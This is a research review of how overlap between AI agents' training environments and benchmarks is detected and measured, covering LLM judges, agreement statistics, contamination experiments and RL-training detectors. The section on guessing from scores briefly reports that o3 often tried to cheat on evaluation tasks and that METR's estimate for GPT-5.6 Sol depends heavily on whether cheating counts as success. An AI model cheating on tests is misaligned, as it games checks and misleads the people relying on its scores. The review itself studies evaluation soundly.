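Suppose the judge compares all ten pairs of five tasks, A to E. It puts A–B in category 5, A–C and B–C in category 7, and C–D in category 8. It puts A–D and B–D in category 3, because the tasks in each pair share photographs but have different goals, and every pair with E in category 1. The four pairs in categories 5, 7 and 8 are flagged, which puts A, B, C and D in one group and leaves E alone in another.

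A and D are in the same group because C contains both, even though the judge did not flag A and D as a pair. If A were in the training set and D in the test set, C would overlap with a task in the other set no matter where it was placed.

Grouping also makes some of the judge's mistakes harmless. If the judge missed the link between A and C, the two would still be connected through B. But if it missed the link between C and D, D could become a test task while C stayed in training, and the agent would practise the whole of D.

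CUA-World's tasks formed 10,618 groups, 94.3% of which contained a single task. Aggarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that contamination is sparse. It looks less sparse when counted by task, because the remaining groups, about 600, hold roughly 2,200 tasks, or 18% of the collection. A random split would have separated many of these tasks from their near-duplicates. The program instead assigned whole groups, largest first, to whichever set was further from its target size. This produced 9,720 training tasks and 2,500 test tasks, with no flagged pair split between the two sets.

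Duplicates that the judge didn't flag could still end up in both training and testing. The judge never compared tasks from different applications, so the same budgeting exercise could appear in training for Microsoft Excel and in testing for LibreOffice Calc. A developer who compared ML tasks only within one problem genre would similarly miss any duplicates in different genres.

The method also assumes that the developer can put any task in either the training set or the test set. MLE-bench's competitions are already fixed as test tasks, so a developer can only delete training tasks that match them. If D were the benchmark task, the developer would have to delete C but could keep A and B.

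### NVIDIA's labels and severity scores

NVIDIA's judge, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, receives only pairs that have already passed an embedding or n-gram test. It is Claude Opus 4.6, and it writes a one-sentence reason before choosing the label that fits best:

- **Direct copy:** the training sample repeats the benchmark question with at most minor edits.
- **Paraphrase:** it states the same specific problem in other words.
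- **Answer leakage:** solving it yields the benchmark's answer, for example because the benchmark question is one of its steps.
- **Method leakage:** the same method solves both, and only surface details or numbers differ.
- **Style overlap:** the two share a topic or format but not a problem.
- **No contamination:** they are unrelated.

The judge also rates severity from 0 (harmless to keep) to 4 (must be removed), and its confidence in that rating from 0 to 4. Regardless of the confidence score, NVIDIA deletes a sample if any of its pairs has one of the first four labels and a severity of 3 or more, so a paraphrase with a severity of 2 stays.

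About 3% of the pairs that reached the judge met this standard. NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples, including 5,878 meant for reinforcement learning.

These labels capture the direction of overlap better than Gym-Anything's do, because one of the two texts is always the training sample. "Answer leakage" covers a training problem that contains the benchmark question, but there is no separate label for a training problem that forms only part of the benchmark question.

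NVIDIA tested the judge on the same altered Terminal-Bench tasks it had used to test word matching and embeddings. The judge flagged 87.5% of them and none of the 731 controls. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it flagged 79.1% of the altered questions and wrongly flagged one of 12,032 controls.

Together, the judge, embeddings and word matching detected 97.2% of paraphrased Terminal-Bench tasks and 94.7% of translated ones, but only 73.6% of "abstractions", in which a language model restated the problem in more general terms. Abstraction is the alteration most like SandMLE's, which removes a task's subject and keeps its structure. Some of these misses are reasonable, because NVIDIA counted every altered version as a copy even if the original was no longer recognizable in it.

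The test leaves out two cases that matter for ML research. All its harmless tasks came from other benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether the judge can tell apart two different tasks from the same benchmark. It also has no pairs designed as examples of answer or method leakage.

### How to test a judge

In a better test, people who understand the tasks label a sample of pairs without seeing the judge's answers, and the sample includes pairs that the judge did not flag. Aggarwal and colleagues offer reviewers a dashboard that shows only flagged pairs, so reviewers can't use it to find duplicates the judge missed. It also displays the judge's scores, which could influence the reviewers. They report that manual checks found several false alarms and very few misses, but they give no error rates.

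Suppose an expert and a judge label the same 100 pairs of ML tasks:

| | Expert: same | Expert: different |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: same** | 6 | 4 |
| **Judge: different** | 4 | 86 |

They agree on 92 pairs, which sounds impressive. But a judge that answered "different" every time would agree with the expert on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) defines it,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

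where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The expert and the judge each say "same" for 10% of pairs, so by chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of them. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.56. The judge that always says "different" scores 0, and perfect agreement scores 1.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is. In *CheckerBench* (2026), a model judge agreed with the majority of three people on 92.7% of 600 items about code-checking tools, almost the same rate as in this example. Its kappa was 0.85, because just over half the items were positive and chance agreement was only 0.51. When one answer dominates, chance agreement is higher, so the same rate of agreement gives a lower kappa. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists agreed 84.7% of the time on whether a human reviewer's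 criticism of a paper was correct, yet kappa was 0.12.

Because duplicates are rare, a random sample of task pairs would have the same problem. A better test includes many likely matches and reports misses and false alarms separately. In the invented example, the judge misses 4 of the 10 duplicates, which is not obvious from either the 92% or the 0.56.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) shows how different the two error rates can be. Three people labelled 100 agent attempts as passes or failures, to check that people could agree (average kappa 0.78). One model judge passed only 2 of the 56 attempts that the majority of people had failed, but failed 12 of the 44 that the majority had passed. In a contamination check, misses usually matter more than false alarms, which only waste a training task.

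Each kind of relation should also have its own rates. In the semantic-duplicate study, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, the judge missed at most 4% of equivalent problems but 30.4% of subsets on one coding benchmark.

Even a very low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when there are many pairs. If a judge wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless pairs, it would have almost a one-in-four chance of raising no false alarms in a test of 731 such pairs. Over CUA-World's 434,699 pairs, it would raise about 870 false alarms, equal to nearly a third of all the pairs flagged there.

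### How far do experts agree?

No published study appears to measure how much experts agree on whether two ML research tasks are the same. The closest evidence is about research proposals and other texts.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 language-processing researchers to look for plagiarism in 50 AI-written research documents. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that maps one-to-one onto earlier work). When an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the researchers who wrote the earlier work to check the score. These researchers reviewed 18 high scores and lowered 6 of them to 2 or 3, leaving the other 12 at 4 or 5, even though they knew the source well and might have been inclined to see copying. Most documents seem to have had only one expert scorer, so the study can't show how often two independent experts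 agree.

People also seem to agree less about meaning than about form. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of AI-written responses were. Their agreement was 0.61 for form and 0.33 for meaning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When annotators saw a pair again after a long delay, they gave the same rating for meaning in 19 of 24 cases. This small sample suggests that individuals are fairly consistent but apply different standards. If so, clearer definitions and worked examples might help.

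Language-model judges aren't clearly more reliable than experts. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a panel of models rated the novelty of the methods in 98 research proposals, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with experts' ratings. That figure is probably an overestimate, because the panel's set-up was chosen partly using the same proposals.

Agreement among models is even weaker evidence. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) asked three models whether AI-generated ideas posed questions that were not in the papers that inspired them. All three agreed on 74.0% of the ideas, and the paper calls the task reliable on this basis. But if each model answered "yes" 90% of the time, regardless of the idea, all three would agree on 73% of the ideas by chance.

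### What the judge is asked and shown

The judge's answer can depend on how the question is worded. SandMLE's wildlife and road-damage tasks have different goals, which suggests Gym-Anything's category 3. Knowing how to do one would directly help with the other, which meets part of the definition of category 4, but that definition also requires the tasks to be nearly interchangeable. NVIDIA's judge could reasonably choose "method leakage" for the same pair. Gym-Anything's prompt adds to the confusion because it includes an instruction to "be liberal", followed by one to use categories 4 to 8 only when the tasks are truly interchangeable or one strictly contains the other.

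Framing can affect experts too. In a study by Si and colleagues, experts who had no reason to suspect plagiarism rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to presume plagiarism, and two of the four example proposals from Si's study received plagiarism scores of 4 and 5. These experts also searched for sources, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

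Both judges read only the tasks' descriptions, so they miss shared data and differences between graders. For ML research tasks, a developer could add a list of files, a few rows of data and the grader's code to each description.

Longer material can also make judgments less reliable. NVIDIA shortens each text to 8,000 characters by cutting the middle, so the judge might not see the metric in a long competition description. Giving the judge the full text may not solve this. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, where judges looked for rule-breaking in records of coding agents' work, most disagreements between judges and people came from runs with exceptionally long logs.

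Having a model read every pair of tasks is more practical for ML research than for general training data. NVIDIA's percentages imply about 23 million training samples and 30,000 benchmark questions, or roughly 700 billion pairs, so NVIDIA had to shortlist pairs. SandMLE's 848 training tasks and the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite make only 18,656 pairs, less than a twentieth of the number that Aggarwal and colleagues' judge read, so a developer can have a model read them all without a shortlist.

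## Does measured similarity predict how much a benchmark score rises?

Similarity scores predict gains only roughly, and nobody appears to have measured the relationship for ML research tasks. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence, which covers puzzles and short coding problems. They searched a real model's training data for semantic duplicates of benchmark problems, then trained models on duplicates to see how the models' scores changed.

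### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

They chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data. They embedded a 1% sample of its pretraining text, from which the model first learns language, and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 GB in total. They compared this data with four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (competitive programming problems), MuSR (here, murder mysteries with two suspects) and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles).

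A model judge compared each coding problem with 100 of the most similar texts from each of five training datasets to identify duplicates. It found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of CodeForces problems. It labelled fewer than 1% of pairs as duplicates when their cosine similarity was below about 0.35. The rate rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60 to 85% above 0.8.

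Among coding problems, duplicates are common at a similarity score of 0.6. Six of Cai and colleagues' synthetic ML tasks scored above 0.6 with the same embedding model. Duplicates may be more or less common at that score among longer ML task descriptions, but the coding result is a good reason to read those six tasks.

Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against their own labels on 190 pairs. It missed many CodeForces subsets and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the test problem was only part of the training problem. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of non-duplicates in any category.

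They conclude that their prevalence figures are lower bounds, but this is doubtful for the share of problems with at least one duplicate. The judge flagged 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs as duplicates. If every unrelated pair had that chance of a false alarm, about 99% of problems would have at least one false alarm among 100 pairs. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, which should have removed many mistakes. More convincingly, about 40% of the MBPP pairs sampled from the most similar 0.1% were duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain. Many MBPP problems, such as finding the volume of a sphere, are also so basic that any large collection of code will contain them.

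Standard filters would have removed very few of these duplicates:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pipeline for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8, with a 13-gram test | 0.09% | 0.00% |
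| Code-clone detection | Not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings, similarity of at least 0.8 | Not run | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The embedding filter's 0.20% looks surprisingly low, given that NVIDIA's embedding test caught most of its altered Terminal-Bench tasks. The two tests used different embedding models and different kinds of duplicate. NVIDIA altered known tasks, whereas 42.9% of sampled MBPP duplicates and 63.2% of sampled CodeForces duplicates were different problems that the same algorithm solves.

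Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test puzzles, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the duplicates probably caused the rise. That is plausible, but this stage also included other tasks, and there was no version trained without the duplicates for comparison. Even if the duplicates caused the whole rise, 4.5 points is a small gain from training on about half the test puzzles.

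### What happened when models trained on duplicates

For the controlled experiments, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. For MuSR, they wrote new stories from the same underlying logic. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues or swapped the subject, for example by turning colours into shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and wrote alternative Python solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked reasoning, and Olmo 3 learned by imitation rather than by reinforcement learning.

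They then tested the model on both halves and on a control benchmark: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. For comparison, they trained models on the texts in Olmo 3's data that had the highest cosine similarity to the benchmark without being duplicates. The table gives the main results as percentages of correct answers.

| Training data | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
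|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR:** none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New stories, same logic | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| Nearest non-duplicates (two sets) | – | 68.6 and 65.3 | 25.1 and 26.7 |
| **ZebraLogic:** none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Paraphrased, shuffled and new subject | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
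| Nearest non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP:** none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Nearest non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or rewritten. The control score barely moved. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that practice on some of a benchmark's items helps with the rest of the benchmark but not with related benchmarks. A likely reason is that the MuSR mysteries all come from the same kind of logic tree, with branches for means, motive and opportunity. After training on 125 of them, a model may have learned to identify the murderer from the way these stories are built.

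An even rise across a benchmark therefore doesn't rule out practice on near-duplicates, so checking whether scores rose mainly on the matched tasks is less informative.

On ZebraLogic, by contrast, exact duplicates raised the score, paraphrases had little effect, and puzzles with all three changes lowered the score by more than eight points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the changes made both the puzzles and the worked solutions too different from the test. Olmo 3 had also already trained on many of these puzzles, so the "unseen" half was not truly unseen.

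MBPP was the one benchmark where generalization was not shallow. Training on semantic duplicates of half the MBPP problems raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the other half and by 11.7 points on HumanEval, the control. These gains seem to reflect better Python programming more than familiarity with MBPP. Training on exact duplicates mainly helped with the problems they copied.

### Does closeness in embedding space matter?

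Training on the nearest non-duplicates raised MuSR accuracy by 2.6 points or lowered it by 0.7, depending on which part of Olmo 3's data they came from. It raised MBPP accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered ZebraLogic accuracy by 14. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that topical similarity alone does not explain the gains from duplicates. Predicting a gain from the nearest texts would have been wrong for ZebraLogic, where most of the close matches were much easier puzzles.

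The MuSR comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the highest cosine similarity between a MuSR mystery and anything in the searched data was only about 0.4. The most similar texts available did not help, but one would expect the same result if gains did depend on similarity.

MBPP is a better test because the training data contained closer matches. On MBPP, the non-duplicates raised accuracy on the other half by 2.4 points, as much as the exact duplicates did. A stronger experiment would compare duplicates and non-duplicates with the same cosine similarity, say 0.8. If only the duplicates helped, the similarity score would be failing to capture a difference that affects accuracy.

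Accuracy after training on MuSR duplicates also depended on which model wrote the worked solutions. It was four to five points lower with solutions from GPT-4.1 mini than with solutions from Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing only the questions could not have predicted this difference.

For environment builders, this suggests treating an embedding score as a reason to inspect a task rather than as a forecast of its effect.

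### A more realistic dose

The experiments above used little besides duplicates, whereas real training data contains a few duplicates among many other examples. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They applied that rate to MuSR by making four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries and mixing these 500 items with 9,500 ordinary examples. Other models trained on 10,000 ordinary examples, or on a mixture with 500 exact copies. These were the percentages of correct answers after ten passes through the data:

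| Model and half of MuSR | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, duplicated half | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, other half | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, duplicated half | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, other half | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, duplicated half | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, other half | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

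Semantic duplicates raised scores on the unmatched half of the items by 10 to 11 points in all three models. Exact copies also raised the two Qwen models' scores on that half, but their clearest effect was near-perfect scores on the copied items. Comparing scores on matched and unmatched items would easily reveal the exact copies in these Qwen models, whereas semantic duplicates left a gap of only three to five points.

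The amount of duplication is realistic for each item but not for the whole dataset. Because all 125 mysteries had duplicates, these made up 5% of the training examples, and training made ten passes over them. The Olmo result is also fragile. After five passes there was no benefit on the other half, and the later gap arose partly because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

The control benchmarks are another weakness. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so a modest improvement in detective reasoning might not have shown up. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which are an odd match for logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the flat control scores only weak evidence against transfer. Their search also does not cover synthetic data from reinforcement learning environments, as they note, so applying their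 numbers to agents that practise ML research for reward would be a guess.

### Practising the task without seeing the test

A model can gain a great deal from practice that contains no duplicates. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They described a model's accuracy $A$ with the formula

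$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to rise above the guessing rate $r$, and $\alpha$ is how fast they rise after that. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

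They then trained every model on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU or 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K, and tested it again. The newer models' advantage almost disappeared. In a further check, training only some of the older models on this kind of data gave them a similar advantage over the rest, and training all of them removed it.

The format of a test alone could create the difference. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when models were scored by the probability they assigned to each possible answer, but they did better when the same answers were listed as options A to D. Training on multiple-choice questions from other tests closed the gap. The training material therefore had to share the task, but it did not have to resemble the test items closely.

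Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend this correction for benchmark comparisons in general. Every model practises the task before the models are compared. On GSM8K, this changed models' ranks by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one model moved by 21. For MLE-bench, it would mean first training every agent on the same Kaggle-style environments. Giving the models enough practice to bring them level is expensive, suitable tasks may not be available, and the evaluator must be able to train every model.

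Equal scores after equal practice show that task practice could produce the newer models' original advantage, and that comparing raw scores doesn't separate the effect of practice from other reasons one model is better than another. They don't prove that the newer models were no better at mathematics to begin with. Hundreds of thousands of maths problems can teach mathematics as well as the format of a test, so the older models may have caught up in real skill.

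*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version of the adjustment that needs no separate practice set, because it uses reinforcement learning at test time. After this adjustment, model rankings on the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA became much more consistent. The method could be useful for ML research, where good practice tasks are scarce, but the published comparison covers maths questions rather than day-long agent runs.

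The Oracle Performance Gap addresses duplicates more directly by comparing the score a model reaches after training on a benchmark's test problems with the score it reaches after training on the benchmark's separate training problems. The study that introduced it used reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen2.5 models with the maths benchmarks MATH and GSM8K, and found the two scores to be nearly the same. If this result holds generally, a search for near-duplicates will miss most of the training problems that raise a score, because other problems from the same source raise it almost as much.

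This result may not be general. The Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models in the MuSR experiment scored 99 to 100% on mysteries they had copied and 66 to 75% on the others, although they learned from worked answers rather than rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* warns that conclusions from contaminated benchmarks on Qwen2.5 models may be unreliable. If a model already knows many of the test problems, either kind of training might bring out that knowledge, which would explain a small gap between them.

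### Evidence from larger datasets and coding agents

Similarity does seem to predict gains when developers use it to select pretraining data in bulk. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and favours the closest. It matched the baseline's performance with 35 to 55% of the computation. This is consistent with the MBPP and ZebraLogic results, because a weak relationship can be useful when averaged over many documents and still predict little about a particular set of a few hundred.

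The nearest thing to a distance experiment with reinforcement learning concerns software agents. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a large open-weight model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 repository and terminal tasks. They then tested it on six benchmarks that differ from the training tasks in various ways:

| Benchmark | Difference from training | Tasks solved before → after | Gain in points |
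|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Same format | 60.1% → 64.8% | 4.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Same format, new harness | 67.4% → 82.0% | 14.6 |
| DeepSWE | Larger features to build | 31.0% → 43.4% | 12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4% → 12.1% | 10.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | As Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% → 7.6% | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | Much longer tasks, new harness | 5.0% → 25.0% | 20.0 |

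The smallest gain was on a benchmark with the same format and harness as the training tasks, and the largest was on the one that looks most distant. In earlier work by the same group, training a different model on office tasks that involved no software engineering raised its SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. Mehta and colleagues attribute the new gains to better working habits, such as checking every requirement and testing against the specification. In the attempts they read, the original model often built most of a feature but missed one detail. Better habits could help even on tasks that share no data or subject with the training environments.

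The table still doesn't show how distance affects gains. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, so its 20-point gain is four more tasks solved. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty and room for improvement, and most scores come from single runs. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks of this kind. They report that no training task overlaps with or derives from a benchmark task, so the experiment covers only the distant end of the scale, with no near-duplicates for comparison.

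### The missing experiment

Mehta and colleagues kept the training tasks fixed and varied the test. For ML research, someone needs to do the reverse by training copies of one model on environments at graded distances from the same evaluation tasks. With MLE-bench as the test, the training sets could be:

1. terminal tasks that involve no machine learning;
2. ML tasks in another format, such as repairing a training script in a code repository;
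3. Kaggle-style tasks with unrelated data and goals;
4. tasks that keep the structure of an MLE-bench competition but change its subject and data, as SandMLE's do;
5. reworded MLE-bench competitions with the original data;
6. the competitions themselves.

Every set would need the same number of tasks, the same kind of reward and a similar starting pass rate. Otherwise a model might learn less from one set because its tasks were too easy, as the nearest ZebraLogic puzzles probably were. The last three sets should draw on only half of the competitions, so that the researchers can see whether scores also rise on the other half. The researchers would also measure each set's similarity with word matching, embeddings, a model judge and direct comparison of data and graders, to find out which measure best predicts the order of the gains.

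A control benchmark is essential, preferably one from outside Kaggle on which the model starts well above zero. For a training set at distance $d$, a simple measure of benchmark-specific improvement is

$$E(d) = \Delta_{\text{benchmark}}(d) - \Delta_{\text{control}}(d)$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in score after training. On the untouched half of MuSR, new stories with the same logic gave 20.2 − 1.0 = 19.2 points. Semantic duplicates of MBPP gave 7.2 − 11.7 = −4.5, because the control improved more than the benchmark. If $E$ fell steadily as the environments became more distant, a similarity score would be a useful warning. If it were large for the last two sets and near zero for the rest, finding duplicates would matter and finer grades of similarity would not. The figures are only comparable if both benchmarks have similar room for improvement.

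Small tests won't be enough to detect gains like SandMLE's, which were only one or two medals. If two models each win medals in 30% of attempts and make one attempt at each of 22 competitions, the difference between their medal rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Eight attempts at all 75 competitions would reduce this to less than three points. But at 24 hours per attempt, that would take up to 14,400 GPU-hours per model. Six training sets with three training runs each would need up to 259,200 GPU-hours for MLE-bench alone, not counting training or the control benchmark.

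A version of this experiment that needs less compute could use SandMLE's generator to create both the training tasks and a new benchmark. The generated tasks take seconds to run, and no model could have seen the benchmark before. Researchers could then repeat only the most informative comparisons on real competitions, to check whether the pattern holds when datasets are large and runs are long.

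## What can be measured when the training environments are secret?

Comparing training environments with evaluation tasks requires access to both, and outsiders rarely have the environments used to train the strongest models. They can look for signs of practice in a model's behaviour or ask the developer. Behavioural tests sometimes detect that a model has practised a particular problem, but none measures how closely its training tasks resemble a benchmark.

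### Guessing from scores

Without a measurement of how similar training environments are to evaluation tasks, people have guessed from models' scores, as in a 2025 forum discussion of OpenAI's o3. METR had tested o3 on RE-Bench and on a broader set of tasks, mostly from HCAST, its suite of 189 software, cybersecurity and ML tasks. o3 did worse than some other models on RE-Bench but had the best result on the broader set. One commenter guessed that o3's training tasks were more similar to HCAST's than to RE-Bench's, but said there were other possible explanations.

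Other people in the discussion suggested explanations for o3's RE-Bench result. It covered only five tasks, so it could have been noise. The model also often tried to cheat on the tasks, which would lower its score if METR counted those attempts as failures.

How cheating is scored can greatly change a result. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success. A gap between a model's scores on two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about what the model trained on.

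An online essay, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that METR publishes a description of each HCAST task, so a developer could order similar tasks from a vendor. This shows that training on tasks similar to HCAST's would be easy to arrange, but it doesn't show that any developer has done so.

### Detecting practice on a particular problem

Older tests for training data look for text to which a model assigns unusually high probability. They suit pretraining, which directly raises the probability of the training text. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers, so training on a task doesn't necessarily make its published solution more probable. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) confirms that contamination from reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour without strengthening the signals that the older tests use.

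Newer tests look for a different sign. A model that has repeatedly earned rewards on a problem tends to settle into a few ways of solving it. Self-Critique, a method from Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, checks whether the model can still find another way:

1. The model solves the problem, always choosing the most probable next token. At each step $t$, the software records the entropy, $H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$, where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is near zero when the model is almost certain what comes next.
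2. The model reads its own answer and has to solve the problem by a different route. The software records the entropies again.
3. The software compares the two lists of entropies, $E_1$ and $E_2$, after adding zeros to the shorter one:

$$\text{score} = \cos(E_1, E_2) \times \frac{\text{length of shorter answer}}{\text{length of longer answer}}$$

If the cosine is 0.9 and the answers have 800 and 1,000 tokens, the score is 0.9 × 800/1,000 = 0.72. A high score means the model took much the same approach despite being told to change it, which suggests it practised the problem.

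To test the method, the team built RL-MIA, a set of problems for which they knew which ones the models had trained on. They trained models on half the problems from two maths competitions, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and on part of two sets of logic puzzles. They then tested whether the detector could distinguish the problems used in training from the rest.

*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes Min-kNN Distance, which can be calculated from the model's answers alone. The method samples 32 answers to one problem and calculates the edit distance between every pair, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. It then finds the distance from each answer to its nearest other answer and averages the ten smallest of these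 distances. A low average means that many answers are nearly the same.

In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) blank out important information in a problem and measure how far and in what direction the model's internal activations move, compared with the same change to similar problems. They also measure how much the activations vary when the blanked problem is reworded. They expect the activations for a problem the model practised in training to react strongly to missing information and weakly to rewording.

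The usual score for such detectors is AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random practised problem above a random unpractised one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | Two answers, with the probabilities of at least the top few tokens | Maths and logic | Averages of 0.70 and 0.64 on two models |
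| Min-kNN Distance | 32 answers, including the reasoning | Maths, logic and short coding problems | Average of 0.70 on eight models |
| LaRA | Activations from every layer | Maths | 0.80, 0.63 and 0.54 on three models |

LaRA can't be used on a closed model, because outsiders have no access to its activations. Even Min-kNN Distance may be hard to use on one, because it compares written reasoning as well as final answers. METR's reports list raw reasoning from OpenAI's models as part of the special access OpenAI provided.

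### How far to trust the detectors

These scores are modest, and some were lower in a later test. On the logic puzzles in RL-MIA, Self-Critique's average AUC was 0.66 in the original paper. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same two models on the same kinds of puzzle, the average was 0.50, no better than guessing.

The samples are also often small. Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so Self-Critique was tested on 15 practised and 15 unpractised problems, which gives the AUC a standard error of about 0.09. LaRA used 30 of each per model, so its AUC of 0.54 is indistinguishable from chance.

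In several tests, the practised and unpractised problems also came from different sources, so a detector could do well by picking up differences in style or difficulty. LaRA took all its unpractised problems from AIME 2026 and its practised ones from each model's own training data. Min-kNN Distance has the same problem on four of its eight models, where its average AUC was 0.72. On the other four, both groups consisted of the same kind of logic puzzle, and the average was only slightly lower, at 0.68, so the method does seem to detect practice.

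A detector with an AUC of 0.7 or 0.8 is not accurate enough to justify accusing a developer of training on a given task. In its best result, LaRA flagged 46% of the problems a model had trained on while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. If a model had trained on five of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, a detector with those rates would flag about two of the five and wrongly flag three or four of the other 70.

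Detection is also harder for old, public tasks, such as most of MLE-bench's competitions. Self-Critique and Min-kNN Distance both worked better on problems that were less likely to have been in the model's pretraining data.

### Exposure is not resemblance

The detectors are designed to determine whether a model was trained on a particular problem. An agent could have trained on a thousand tasks very similar to a benchmark task, but not on the task itself, and be correctly classified as unexposed to it.

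The signal is also less clear in practice because training changes a model's answers to similar problems it hasn't practised. Zhang and colleagues counted three-token fragments of mathematical reasoning that recurred across a model's answers to the same problem. Over 150 steps of training, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 for practised problems and from 840 to 3,476 for unpractised ones. Most of the narrowing in the model's answers therefore carried over to problems it hadn't practised.

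Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They trained reasoning models to imitate worked solutions to half of a benchmark's questions. The models became more confident on the other half too, and nearly all the detectors the researchers tried did little better than guessing. In a separate experiment, imitation training on test questions left detectable traces, but a short period of reinforcement learning then weakened those traces while most of the accuracy gain remained. Many agents are trained in this order, so the problem may be common.

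The signal also appears on problems similar to those in training, which makes exposure harder to detect but might help measure resemblance. A researcher could test this by training a model on tasks at known distances from a benchmark and checking whether its answers to the benchmark become more uniform as the distance shrinks. The published tests of these three methods don't include that experiment.

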